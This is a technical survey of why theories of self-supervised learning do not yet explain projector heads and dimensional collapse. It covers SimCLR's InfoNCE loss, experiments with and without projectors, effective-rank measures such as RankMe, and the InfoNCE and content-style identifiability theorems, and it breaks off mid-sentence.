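# Why theories of self-supervised learning do not yet explain the projector head or dimensional collapse

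## Self-supervised training, the projector and collapsed dimensions

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data. For example, the network may have to fill in a missing part of an image, or recognise that two altered copies come from the same photograph. The purpose of the task is to make the network learn useful features, which are the lists of numbers it computes from each image. A modest amount of labelled data can then turn these features into a classifier or a detector. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes vision models trained this way that match, and in some cases surpass, models trained with labels on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of about 1.2 million photographs.

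Two facts about these models still lack an agreed explanation. First, practitioners train them with a small extra network on top, called the projector, and then discard it because the layer beneath it gives better features. Second, their outputs often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which is called dimensional collapse.

### One image through SimCLR

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the design that later theoretical work most often uses as its example. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of a photograph. For each copy, it crops a random region, stretches that region back to full size, distorts the colours and applies some blur. If the photograph shows a red car in a street, one copy may show the bonnet with an orange tint and the other a door and a wheel in near-grey.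 The random alterations are called augmentations, the altered copies are called views, and the two views together form a positive pair.

Chen and colleagues noticed that crops from one photograph tend to have similar colour histograms, so a network trained with cropping alone could match them by colour and learn little about the objects they show. Adding colour distortion blocks that shortcut. Two crops from one photograph also don't always show the same thing. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) used a pretrained classifier to estimate that about 15% of ImageNet pairs under standard cropping show different kinds of thing, such as a mug in one crop and food in the other.

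Each view x then goes through the main network, the backbone f, which outputs the representation r = f(x). In SimCLR's default version, f is a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and r is a list of 2,048 numbers. The projector p, a network with one hidden layer, maps r to the embedding u = p(f(x)), a list of 128 numbers. The training loss depends only on u.

That loss is InfoNCE. A batch of N photographs gives 2N views. For view i, whose partner is view j, the loss is

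ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(uᵢ, uⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(uᵢ, uₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and τ is a positive constant, the temperature. The sum in the denominator runs over every view in the batch except i itself. The fraction is therefore a probability: the chance of picking the right partner out of 2N − 1 candidates if more similar candidates are exponentially more likely choices. The 2(N − 1) wrong candidates are the negatives. SimCLR takes them from the rest of the batch whatever they show, so a second red car counts as a negative too.

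For example, with N = 4,096, SimCLR's default, each view has 8,190 negatives. If all embeddings are equally similar, the right partner has probability 1/8,191 and the loss is about 9.01. If the partner instead has similarity 0.9 and every negative has similarity 0, with τ = 0.1, the partner contributes exp(9), about 8,103, and the negatives contribute 8,190 in total. The partner's probability is then close to one half, and the loss falls to about 0.70. Training averages the loss over all positive pairs, in both orders, and adjusts f and p together to lower it. This moves the embeddings of partners closer together and those of different photographs apart.

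After training, researchers discard p and keep f. They usually evaluate f with a linear probe, which means they freeze f, compute r for a labelled dataset, and fit a linear classifier to those vectors. The classifier can only weight and add the coordinates of r, so its accuracy shows how much class information can be extracted from r linearly. SimCLR's ResNet-50 reached 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe.

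Even in these first experiments, better performance on the training task did not always mean higher probe accuracy. When Chen and colleagues raised τ from 0.05 to 0.1, the network picked the right partner less often (87.8%, down from 90.5%), but probe accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.4%. Removing the normalisation from the cosine similarity gave the highest partner-picking accuracy, about 92%, but the lowest probe accuracy, 57%. A lower loss on the embedding therefore does not reliably indicate a better representation.

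### Methods without negatives

Several later methods don't use negatives. BYOL trains a student network to predict a teacher network's output for the other view. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's, and a stop-gradient prevents gradients from flowing through the teacher. SimSiam drops the moving average but keeps the stop-gradient, and DINO trains the student to match the teacher's softmax probabilities. BYOL and SimSiam also have a predictor, a small network placed after the projector on the student's side only. Balestriero and colleagues report that SimSiam's ImageNet accuracy falls below 1% without the predictor.

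Another family of methods constrains the statistics of the embeddings directly. Barlow Twins penalises correlation between embedding coordinates. VICReg's loss pulls partners together, keeps every coordinate varying and drives the covariances between coordinates towards zero. LeJEPA, from 2025, pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which varies equally in all directions. Aubret and colleagues surveyed these families and found that most recent methods still use the same backbone-and-projector design, so the puzzles are not limited to InfoNCE.

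### Complete and dimensional collapse

All of these devices guard against complete collapse, in which a network gives every image the same output. If a loss only pulled partners together, this trivial solution would minimize it. InfoNCE rules it out because identical embeddings leave the loss at chance level, which is 9.01 in the example above.

Dimensional collapse is milder and harder to see. Different images still get different outputs, but the outputs vary almost entirely within a subspace with fewer dimensions than the vectors have coordinates. Hua and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of collapse in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) and tied dimensional collapse to strong correlation between coordinates. For example, if an output has two coordinates, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99, each coordinate looks normal by itself, but nearly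 all the points lie close to one diagonal line.

The covariance matrix makes this visible. For n embeddings with mean ū it is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)(uᵢ − ū)ᵀ

and its eigenvalues are the variances along the cloud's own perpendicular axes. In the two-coordinate case they are 1.99 and 0.01. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, accordingly define dimensional collapse by eigenvalues that fall below a small threshold. They do not ask for exact zeros, which real data hardly ever produce.

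One can compute the same matrix for r instead of u, and the results may differ. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the embedding's 128 dimensions had collapsed in a standard SimCLR model. The 2,048-dimensional representation collapsed when the model was trained without a projector, and a projector prevented this. So u can lose dimensions while r keeps them. This difference matters greatly to the user because p and its output are discarded after training, and only a collapse of r remains in the finished model.

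The literature often doesn't distinguish these cases. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* has a section on the dimensional collapse "of representations" but locates the collapse in the projector's output. Manna and colleagues define dimensional collapse for the backbone's output, whereas Aubret and colleagues use the term for a fall in rank between backbone and projector. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) has the clearest convention, which uses "embedding" for the projector's output and "representation" for the backbone's.

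A difference in rank between the representation and the embedding can also come from their sizes. SimCLR's embedding has a sixteenth as many coordinates as its representation, so its maximum rank is lower however the network is trained. Garrido and colleagues avoided this by using projectors with layers of 8,192, 8,192 and 2,048 units, which are wide enough that the architecture doesn't force a loss of rank.

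### Effective rank

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its non-zero eigenvalues, and that is too crude for the purpose, because rounding error alone can turn a zero into a tiny positive number. An effective rank counts dimensions by how much variance they carry. The participation ratio is a simple version, which neuroscientists use for recordings of many neurons, as in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*. For eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d it is

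effective rank = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If the variance is spread evenly over M directions and is zero in the rest, the ratio equals M. In four dimensions, for example, eigenvalues of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 4²/4 = 4. Eigenvalues of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) give 1²/0.9412, or about 1.06, because the cloud is nearly a line, although its ordinary rank is still 4. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same positive number does not change the ratio, so it measures the cloud's shape but not its size. Under complete collapse, every eigenvalue is zero and the ratio is undefined.

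Not all papers use this formula. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) divides the eigenvalues by their sum, computes the entropy of the resulting fractions and takes its exponential. For (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) that gives about 1.18. RankMe applies the same entropy formula to the singular values of the embedding matrix. For embeddings with mean zero, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, which shrinks the gap between large and small values and raises the result to about 2.23. The same cloud thus scores 1.06, 1.18 or 2.23 depending on the formula, so comparing scores between papers means little without checking which formula each one used.

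A low effective rank also does not necessarily mean that information has been lost. In the example, the spread along each minor axis is about a tenth of the spread along the major one. A linear probe can compensate with a weight about ten times as large, unless noise obscures the signal, but no weight can recover information from a direction with zero variance.

### Latent factors and identifiability

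To say what a network should learn, theorists need a model of how images are produced. In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) describe a generator G that works like a renderer. It takes a list of latent factors z, such as the object "car", the colour red, a position and the lighting, and produces an image x = G(z). The network receives only x. An augmentation changes some of the latent factors. Colour distortion, for example, changes the colour and perhaps the lighting, but not the object.

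Identifiability is the guarantee that, under given assumptions about G and about how positive pairs arise, any network that minimises the loss has recovered z up to a stated ambiguity. Some ambiguity is unavoidable. As Reizinger and colleagues point out, a colour can be described by its red, green and blue components or by its hue, saturation and brightness without changing the image.

Suppose the three factors are colour, position and lighting, each a single number, and a trained network outputs (colour + position, colour − position, 2 × lighting). Neither of the first two coordinates is a factor, but half their sum is the colour. This network has recovered the factors up to an invertible linear map, which a linear probe can undo. Another network outputs (position, lighting, position + lighting), and no probe can recover colour from that. The third coordinate is the sum of the first two,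 so one eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is zero and the output has collapsed by a dimension.

Suppose an output has as many coordinates as there are factors and recovers all of them up to an invertible linear map. If the factors vary independently, no eigenvalue can be exactly zero. A collapsed output would therefore mean that the network has not reached the optimum in the theorem or that the theorem's assumptions do not fit the data. The variances can still be very unequal, so a low effective rank alone does not contradict the theorem.

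Symbols vary from paper to paper, and z is the most confusing. Chen and colleagues use it for the embedding, while Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, uses it for the representation. The table gives one fixed set of symbols.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In SimCLR's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | backbone | main network, kept after training | f |
| r = f(x) | representation | backbone output, used afterwards | h |
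| p | projector | small network, discarded after training | g |
| u = p(f(x)) | embedding | projector output, where the loss applies | z |
| z | latent factors | hidden variables behind an image | – |
| G | generator | unknown function with x = G(z) | – |

### What needs explaining

Reizinger and colleagues list the projector and dimensional collapse among the things identifiability theory does not yet explain, and discuss both under the heading "the projector gap". The gap is easier to examine as separate questions, because answering one may not answer the others.

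Why does training with p give a better r? Probe accuracy is more than ten percentage points higher in a training run with a projector than in one without. Manna and colleagues ask why, if what the projector does is so useful, the last of the backbone's many layers doesn't learn to do it when there is no projector.

Why is r better than u within a single run? Chaudhry calls the practice "train-with, deploy-without" and gives the example of sorting cats by coat colour. Training with colour distortion rewards embeddings that ignore colour, which the sorting task needs. That makes a poor u unsurprising, but it does not explain why f should keep colour information when f could discard it just as well as p.

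Jing and colleagues found that the embeddings of their SimCLR model left some of the 128 available dimensions unused. They had expected the embeddings to spread across all of them, because InfoNCE pushes the embeddings of different images apart. The collapse therefore needs an explanation.

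## What experiments show about projectors and rank

### Training with and without a projector

In 2020, Chen and colleagues measured the projector's effect by training SimCLR on ImageNet without a projector, with a linear projector, which only multiplies the representation by a matrix, and with their default nonlinear projector. They then fitted a linear probe to each representation. The probe's accuracy with the nonlinear projector was about 3 percentage points higher than with the linear one and more than 10 points higher than with no projector. Changing the number of coordinates in the embedding hardly affected these results.

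The projector had a larger effect in later experiments. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and got 51.5% accuracy without a projector, 61.1% with a linear one and 66.5% with a nonlinear one. *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations* (Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) reports that VICReg reached 48.6% without a projector and 58.4%, 65.1% and 68.4% with projectors of one, two and three layers. Each added layer helped less than the one before. Widening the three-layer projector from 512 to 8,192 units per layer raised accuracy from 63.5% to 68.4%.

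Part of this gain arises because a projector makes training much less sensitive to mismatched positive pairs. Balestriero and colleagues trained VICReg only on pairs whose two views showed similar content, as judged by a second network. This filtering raised accuracy from 50.1% to 56.4% without a projector, but only from 68.9% to 69.5% with one. Even with filtered pairs, the model with a projector was 13 points ahead, so mismatched pairs can't account for most of the difference. The filter also relied on information that self-supervised training doesn't use, because the second network had learned from ImageNet's labels.

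### Accuracy before and after the projector

In SimCLR's original experiments, probing the representation also gave an accuracy more than 10 points higher than probing the same model's embedding. Garrido and colleagues later measured both outputs on many more datasets. The table shows some of their results for models trained on ImageNet. For each output, they varied one training setting (the covariance weight in VICReg, the temperature in SimCLR) and kept the model with the best ImageNet accuracy, so the two columns for a method may come from different runs.

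| Test dataset | VICReg, representation | VICReg, embedding | SimCLR, representation | SimCLR, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.2% | 59.7% | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Places205 (scenes) | 51.2% | 42.7% | 52.4% | 41.2% |
| EuroSat (satellite images) | 96.2% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.4% |
| iNaturalist18 (species) | 38.4% | 13.5% | 39.2% | 10.3% |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 55.7% | 12.0% | 54.4% | 14.0% |

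The gap is widest on the two datasets with the finest distinctions. A probe on VICReg's embedding identifies car models less than a quarter as often as a probe on its representation. Embedding size can't explain the gap, because these models' embeddings are as large as their representations. Garrido and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with a three-layer network on SUN397, another scene dataset, and found the same pattern on both sides of the projector. If the embedding still holds the missing class information in nonlinear form, that network did not recover it.

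Chen and colleagues suspected that the projector discards whatever the augmentations change. To test this, they trained small networks to identify the augmentation applied to an image from either the representation or the embedding, each with 2,048 coordinates. For rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy was 67.6% from the representation and 25.6% from the embedding. For added noise, where guessing gives 50%, it was 99.5% and 59.6%. However, for whether an image was in colour or grey, where guessing gives 80%, accuracy was almost as high from the embedding (97.4%) as from the representation (99.3%). SimCLR turns views grey at random during training, so the embedding had kept some information that the augmentations change.

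The projector's output can be better than the representation. Balestriero and colleagues describe experiments in which positive pairs came from class labels instead of augmentations, and the projector's last layer gave the best ImageNet accuracy.

### Linear, frozen and random projectors

Nonlinear projectors have an advantage over linear ones when the projector learns. Mialon and colleagues also trained VICReg with random projector weights, which they either kept fixed throughout training or redrew at every step. The backbone can still learn because gradients pass through the projector, even though they do not update its weights. Random linear projectors reached between 50.0% and 54.3%, depending mostly on their width, and random nonlinear ones reached between 50.9% and 54.9%. At a width of 8,192, the linear projector was 0.8 points better than a three-layer nonlinear one when the weights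 were redrawn at every step, and 2 points worse when they stayed fixed.

A linear projector can match a nonlinear one, but only if neither is trained. Both then fall far short of the 68.4% reached with a trained three-layer projector, though they still beat the 48.6% reached with no projector. *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2020) had already found that, in contrastive training, a frozen, randomly initialised nonlinear projector gave better representations than no projector. Some of the projector's benefit therefore doesn't depend on training it, although most of it does.

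With SimCLR, a linear projector doesn't need to learn to give its full benefit. Jing and colleagues compared several restricted versions:

| Projector in SimCLR | ImageNet probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Orthogonal matrix | 52.2% |
| Learned diagonal matrix | 60.2% |
| Learned matrix | 61.1% |
| Fixed low-rank matrix | 62.3% |
| Fixed low-rank diagonal matrix | 62.7% |
| Learned, nonlinear, two layers | 66.5% |

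An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the representation without changing any length or angle. InfoNCE depends only on angles here, so the loss is the same as with no projector, and the accuracy is almost the same. A low-rank matrix ignores some directions of the representation. The simplest example is a fixed low-rank diagonal matrix, which passes some coordinates to the loss and leaves out the rest. This matrix did slightly better than a fully learned one, as Jing and colleagues had expected from their theory of how linear layers train.

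None of the linear versions reached the accuracy of the nonlinear projector. *An Empirical Study on Improving SimCLR's Nonlinear Projection Head* (2024) makes the same distinction, stating that there is no compelling evidence that nonlinear projectors are redundant, as there is for linear ones. Jing and colleagues also caution that even their fixed selection relies on a kind of nonlinear projector, because the last block of the backbone acts as one. Removing the projector may therefore leave part of its function in the network.

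### A projector built from radial basis functions

Most projectors use the same nonlinear function, the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Schliebitz, Tapken and Atzmueller (2026), in *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning*, tried a different kind of nonlinearity. Each unit in their projector has a learned centre c and a learned shape parameter ε. In the Gaussian version, its output for an input x is

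exp(−(ε‖x − c‖)²)

This is 1 when x is at the centre and falls towards 0 as x moves away. They combined these units with linear layers and trained SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam, MoCo and SwAV on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's classes, and on three subsets of Google's Open Images with 10, 30 and 50 classes.

Averaged over methods and datasets, the best accuracy with the new projector was about half a percentage point below the best with the usual one. It was higher on ImageNet-100 (92% against 90%) and lower on the 50-class subset (54% against 55%). BYOL gained about 2 to 4 points on every dataset. The Gaussian function worked best, while the multiquadric and its inverse sometimes reduced accuracy a lot or even caused collapse.

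This comparison favours the new projector. Schliebitz and colleagues ran 216 variants of it on each dataset but only 9 baselines, then compared the best results, so the new projector had 24 times as many chances to produce a lucky run. Their backbones also started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so the projector had less to contribute, especially on ImageNet-100. The experiment cannot show how much either projector helped, because it included no runs with a linear projector or without a projector. It does suggest that a projector can work without ReLU.

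### Which dimensions the embeddings use

Jing and colleagues examined a SimCLR model with the standard two-layer projector after 100 epochs of training. They computed the covariance matrix of its embeddings of ImageNet's validation images and plotted the matrix's 128 singular values from largest to smallest. For a covariance matrix, these equal the eigenvalues. The plot's logarithmic scale makes small variances distinguishable from those that are practically zero.

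The reported result is only that "a number of" the singular values drop to zero, without the fraction of dimensions lost. Any exact count would depend on the threshold for treating a value as zero. Because the representation does not collapse in this way when SimCLR has a projector, the drop must appear between the backbone's output and the loss.

Chen and colleagues had found a related pattern in a linear projector. If u = Wr for a matrix W, the covariance matrices of the embedding and the representation satisfy

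Cᵤ = W Cᵣ Wᵀ

so the embedding's rank can't exceed the rank of W, however many dimensions the representation uses. They trained a W with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, which could have kept every dimension. It ended up with relatively few large eigenvalues, and they concluded that it was approximately low-rank. The evidence is indirect, because the eigenvalues of a matrix that is not symmetric can differ from its singular values, which determine how much it shrinks each direction.

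Garrido and colleagues also found collapsed embeddings in DINO, which uses no negatives, so dimensional collapse does not depend on them. A nonlinear projector can also increase rank. When they trained VICReg on iNaturalist with 8,192-dimensional embeddings, the effective rank of the embeddings exceeded 2,048, although the projector's input had only 2,048 dimensions.

A nonlinear projector can raise the rank of its input by bending it into extra dimensions. For example, if a projector turns a single number x into the pair (x, x²), the outputs lie on a parabola. Their covariance matrix has two non-zero eigenvalues, even though one number determines each point. The projector has raised the rank without adding information, so Garrido and colleagues capped their rank scores at 2,048 in that experiment.

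### How well rank predicts accuracy

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe, their measure of effective rank, on 110 models trained with SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of VICReg and DINO. They varied settings such as the temperature, the loss weights and the learning rate. For each model, they computed the effective rank of the embeddings from 25,600 images and compared it with the accuracy of probes on the representations across 11 datasets. Among models trained with the same method, those whose embeddings had a higher effective rank usually had better representations. The effective rank of the embeddings, which are discarded after training, therefore gives information about the representations that users keep.

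Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that a linear probe's predictions have rank at most one higher than the embeddings, because the probe only multiplies the embeddings by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and the label for each image is a list with a 1 for its class and 0 everywhere else. If the embeddings have rank 99, the predictions have rank at most 100. They therefore leave at least 90% of the squared size of the labels unexplained, by a standard theorem about low-rank approximation.

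But this limit applies to squared error, and a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score. Two dimensions can be enough for that. If each of the 1,000 classes is represented by its own point on a circle, and the score for a class is the dot product of the representation with that class's point, the correct class always scores highest. The margin would be tiny, so noise would cause many errors, but low rank alone doesn't force any. The evidence linking rank to classification accuracy is therefore mainly experimental.

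Garrido and colleagues tested whether rank can replace labels when choosing training settings. They varied one setting at a time and picked the value that gave the highest rank, as measured by RankMe. Across nine choices, the representations' ImageNet accuracy was on average about 0.4 points lower than with choices based on ImageNet's labels. The largest loss, 1.4 points, came from choosing SimCLR's temperature. A competing measure, α-ReQ, which is based on how fast the eigenvalues decay, did much worse in some cases. For SimCLR's weight decay, the value chosen using α-ReQ gave 32.3% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for the value chosen using RankMe. α-ReQ assumes that the eigenvalues follow a power law, and Garrido and colleagues found that collapsed embeddings violate this assumption.

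RankMe was less reliable on some other datasets. When it was used to choose VICReg's covariance weight, accuracy on StanfordCars was 51.1%, compared with 55.7% for the choice based on ImageNet's labels. On CLEVR-Count, where the task is to count objects, using RankMe to choose SimCLR's temperature lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. On EuroSat, the models' scores were too similar to show a clear relationship between rank and accuracy. Some models with full-rank embeddings also performed poorly. Garrido and colleagues concluded that high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. For instance, if a network gave every image an arbitrary random vector, its embeddings would be useless even though they would have nearly the highest possible rank.

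They also warn against using rank to compare different methods, because methods differ in other ways that affect accuracy. Their paper reports a correlation above 0.99, but it is between the rank of embeddings on ImageNet and their rank on other datasets, not between rank and accuracy. Mialon and colleagues found a similar limit for the statistical independence of pairs of coordinates in the representation, which was associated with accuracy within a method but not across methods.

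Later measures use more than rank. Schliebitz and colleagues describe LiDAR, a 2024 extension of RankMe that also takes the augmentations into account. Their own measure works only with the radial basis function projector and compares the distances between the projector's learned centres with its units' shape parameters. The measure's correlation with probe accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 across their four datasets. Each correlation includes all 216 runs, and the badly failed ones can make it high even if the measure separates good models poorly. Schliebitz and colleagues did not test RankMe on the same runs.

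### The facts to explain

1. In 100-epoch runs of SimCLR and VICReg, a learned nonlinear projector raised the representation's ImageNet probe accuracy by 15 to 20 points.
2. In SimCLR, a learned linear projector gave about 10 points, and a fixed low-rank one gave slightly more.
3. In VICReg, random projectors that did not learn gave between 1 and 6 points, with little difference between linear and nonlinear ones.
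4. With standard augmentations, the representation gave better probe accuracy than the embedding, especially for fine distinctions. The embedding also revealed less about most augmentations, though it still showed whether an image was grey.
5. Some of the 128 dimensions of SimCLR's embedding had almost no variance, while the representation beneath it did not collapse in this way.
6. Within a method, higher embedding rank usually went with better representations, but the highest rank did not always give the best one.
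7. Radial basis function projectors came within about half a point of the usual ones on average, in tests that started from pretrained backbones.

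## What identifiability theorems prove about the trained output

Identifiability theorems start from assumptions about how images and positive pairs arise, and derive which output minimizes the loss. The central result for InfoNCE is in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021). It is about the output that the loss is computed on, which in SimCLR is the embedding u, and it treats the backbone and projector as one network.

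### What the InfoNCE theorem assumes

The theorem needs seven assumptions:

1. The latent factors of an image form a vector z with d coordinates and length 1. This makes z a point on a sphere, and every point on the sphere is equally likely.
2. Given z, the latent vector z′ of the partner view follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is the sphere's counterpart of a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions. Its density is P(z′ | z) = exp(κ z·z′)/C, where z·z′ is the inner product, C is a constant, and a larger κ means that partners lie closer together.
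3. The generator G never produces the same image from two different latent vectors.
4. The embedding also has d coordinates, and its length is √(τκ), where τ is the temperature.
5. The network is differentiable and flexible enough to reach the best possible loss.
6. The number of negatives is infinite, and the loss averages over the whole distribution of images, not over a finite dataset.
7. Training finds the global minimum.

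SimCLR normalizes every embedding to length 1, so the fourth assumption requires τ = 1/κ. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, the positive pairs would need κ = 10.

Under these assumptions, u is a copy of z that may be rotated, reflected and rescaled. The network has inverted the generator, and a linear probe on u can recover every latent factor.

### From the loss to a rotation

Write u(z) for the embedding of the image that G produces from z. The proof has three steps.

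**InfoNCE becomes a cross-entropy.** With M negatives, the loss for one pair is

−u(z)·u(z′)/τ + log Σₖ exp(u(z)·u(zₖ)/τ)

where the sum runs over the negatives. SimCLR's sum also includes the partner, but one term makes no difference among infinitely many. Subtracting log M turns the sum into an average, and as M grows, this average approaches the mean over all images. Because the latents are uniform, that mean is an integral over the sphere divided by the sphere's area |S|. The loss therefore approaches

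loss − log M + log |S| → −log Q(z′ | z), with Q(z′ | z) = exp(u(z)·u(z′)/τ) / C(z)

where C(z) is the integral that makes Q a probability density. Q is the network's implicit guess about which latent vectors are likely partners of z. Averaged over positive pairs, −log Q is the cross-entropy between the true distribution P and the guess Q.

**The minimum fixes the inner products.** A cross-entropy is smallest when the guess equals the truth, so at the optimum Q = P. Taking logarithms gives

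u(z)·u(z′)/τ = log [P(z′ | z) / P(z′)] + a term that doesn't depend on z′

The ratio in brackets compares how likely z′ is as a partner of z with how likely it is as a random image. The similarity of two embeddings thus measures this ratio on a logarithmic scale. For the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the right-hand side is κ z·z′ plus some number c(z). Setting z′ = z shows that c(z) is zero, because both sides then equal κ by the assumption about length. Hence

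u(z)·u(z′) = τκ z·z′

**Preserved inner products imply a rotation.** If d latent vectors of length 1 are perpendicular to one another, then by the last equation their embeddings are also perpendicular. Since the embedding space has d dimensions, these embeddings can serve as its axes. By the same equation, the embedding of any latent vector z has coordinates along these axes proportional to the coordinates of z along the original d vectors. So u(z) = √(τκ) A z, where A is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Zimmermann and colleagues prove this with an extension of the Mazur-Ulam theorem, a classical result about maps that preserve distances.

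Other versions of the theorem cover latents that fill a box or another convex region. If the loss uses the same distance as the distribution of positive pairs, the output recovers the latents up to an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. For some distances, only the order, sign and scale of the latents remain ambiguous.

To test the theory, they generated data from ten latent factors with a random neural network and trained a second network on this data with a contrastive loss. When the assumptions held, a linear regression on the trained output explained 99.4% of the variance in the latents, compared with 99.7% for a network trained directly on the true latents and 67% for the untransformed data. The score stayed above 98% in all the cases they tabulated where the distribution of the latents or of the positive pairs didn't match the assumptions. It fell sharply only when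 the latents as a whole were more concentrated than the positive pairs, so that a random image was as close to a view as the view's positive partner was.

### Why this output has full rank

Symmetry gives the covariance of the latents. Reversing the sign of one coordinate leaves a uniform distribution on the sphere unchanged, so every coordinate has mean zero and every covariance between two coordinates equals its own negative, which means it is zero. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1 and all coordinates are alike, so each has variance 1/d. For embeddings of length 1, where u = Az,

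Cov(u) = A Cov(z) Aᵀ = A (I/d) Aᵀ = I/d

where I is the identity matrix. All d eigenvalues equal 1/d. With SimCLR's 128 coordinates, each would be about 0.0078, and the effective rank would be 128 by any of the formulas.

The theorem thus predicts no dimensional collapse, but Jing and colleagues found almost no variance in some of the 128 dimensions, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in practice. The equal variances follow directly from the first assumption, that the latents are uniform, because the output's distribution has the same shape as the latents' distribution.

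The result also depends on the embedding having as many dimensions as the latent space. Suppose that images had only 30 latent coordinates while the embedding had 128. The first two steps of the proof would still hold: thirty perpendicular latent vectors would have perpendicular embeddings, and these would account for the full length of every other embedding. All embeddings would then lie in a 30-dimensional subspace, with 30 eigenvalues of 1/30 and 98 of zero. The eigenvalues would show dimensional collapse even though the embedding had lost no latent factor.

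Real images may well be in this position. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, point out that self-supervised networks often have hundreds or thousands of output dimensions, while estimates of the intrinsic dimension of image data are usually a few tens. In networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the eigenvalues dropped off after a low two-digit number of dimensions. But surplus coordinates can't fully explain SimCLR's behavior. They would leave every latent factor readable from the embedding, yet Garrido and colleagues found that even a nonlinear probe did much worse on the embedding than on the representation.

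### Factors that augmentations change

The von Mises-Fisher assumption allows every latent factor to change a little, and all of them equally. Real augmentations, such as colour distortion, are more selective. Some later theorems keep the spherical model and let factors change by different amounts, but *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the factors into content c, which is the same in both views of a positive pair, and style s, which may differ.

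The theorem's assumptions about the latents are weaker in one respect, because the factors need not be independent or uniform. Content may even cause style, as when the kind of animal affects the colour of its coat. But the theorem requires a smooth generator with a smooth inverse, latents that can take any value in their range, and augmentations that give each style factor some chance of changing.

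The version closest to SimCLR considers an output u with one coordinate per content factor, each between 0 and 1. It minimises

E ‖u(x) − u(x′)‖² − H(u(x))

where x and x′ are the two views and H is the differential entropy, which is largest when the outputs spread evenly over the available space. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this kind as the number of negatives grows. The lowest possible value is zero, and some function of content alone always reaches it. Any other network that reaches zero must give both views the same output, and so it can't depend on style. It must also fill the unit cube evenly, from which von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that different content gives different outputs.

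The optimal output therefore contains all the information about content, and information about style only as far as content predicts it. The output can be any invertible function of the content, not just a rotation of it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover the content factors.

This output also has full rank. Points spread evenly over a unit cube have variance 1/12 in each coordinate and no correlation between coordinates, so the covariance matrix is I/12. An embedding can use every dimension and still fail to encode the colour of the car. High rank rules out redundant coordinates, but it doesn't show which factors the coordinates describe.

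In simulations with five content and five style factors, the trained output explained essentially all the variance in content (R² = 1.00) and very little in style (0.07) when all factors were independent. When style depended on content, the style score rose to 0.80. When Von Kügelgen and colleagues used fewer than five output coordinates, the output held a mixture of some of the content. When they used more than five, the network used the extra coordinates to encode style, because this raised the entropy.

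They then rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and colours, and trained a network with a SimCLR-style loss and eight output coordinates. When they made positive pairs by changing the colours in the renderer, a linear classifier on the output identified the kind of object every time, and the output contained no trace of the spotlight's or background's colour. The results matched the theorem less well when they augmented finished images, as practitioners do. None of the augmentations changes the kind of object, so the output should have preserved that information under each of them. Yet accuracy was 42% with colour distortion alone and 14% with small crops alone, which is chance for seven classes. Using both together raised it to 100%. One explanation is that altering a finished image creates features that the renderer could not have produced. If two views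 share such a feature, the network can use it to match them and ignore the object.

In an appendix, von Kügelgen and colleagues compare the eight-coordinate output with the 100-coordinate layer before the projection. When only colours changed between views, one coordinate of the object's position was content, so according to the theorem the output should keep it. The score for that coordinate was 0.15 at the output and 0.88 at the earlier layer. They concluded that the earlier layer is useful because it keeps content that the output loses, and suspected that a limited number of negatives makes some content unnecessary for telling images apart.

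They also wrote that the earlier layer did not preserve style notably better, but their own results include clear exceptions. When positions changed between views, the spotlight's position counted as style. Its score was 0.00 at the output and 0.59 at the earlier layer, and it could not have been inferred from content, because the renderer set it independently of every content factor. The earlier layer, which the theorem does not cover, thus kept both content and style that were missing from the output. This is in line with Chen and colleagues' finding that the representation contains more information about the augmentations. Some of the difference may arise because the earlier layer has more than twelve times as many coordinates as the output.

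### Guarantees for the layer before a linear map

Another group of theorems does cover a layer below the end of the network. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that choose a target y for an input x from a set of candidates S, with probability

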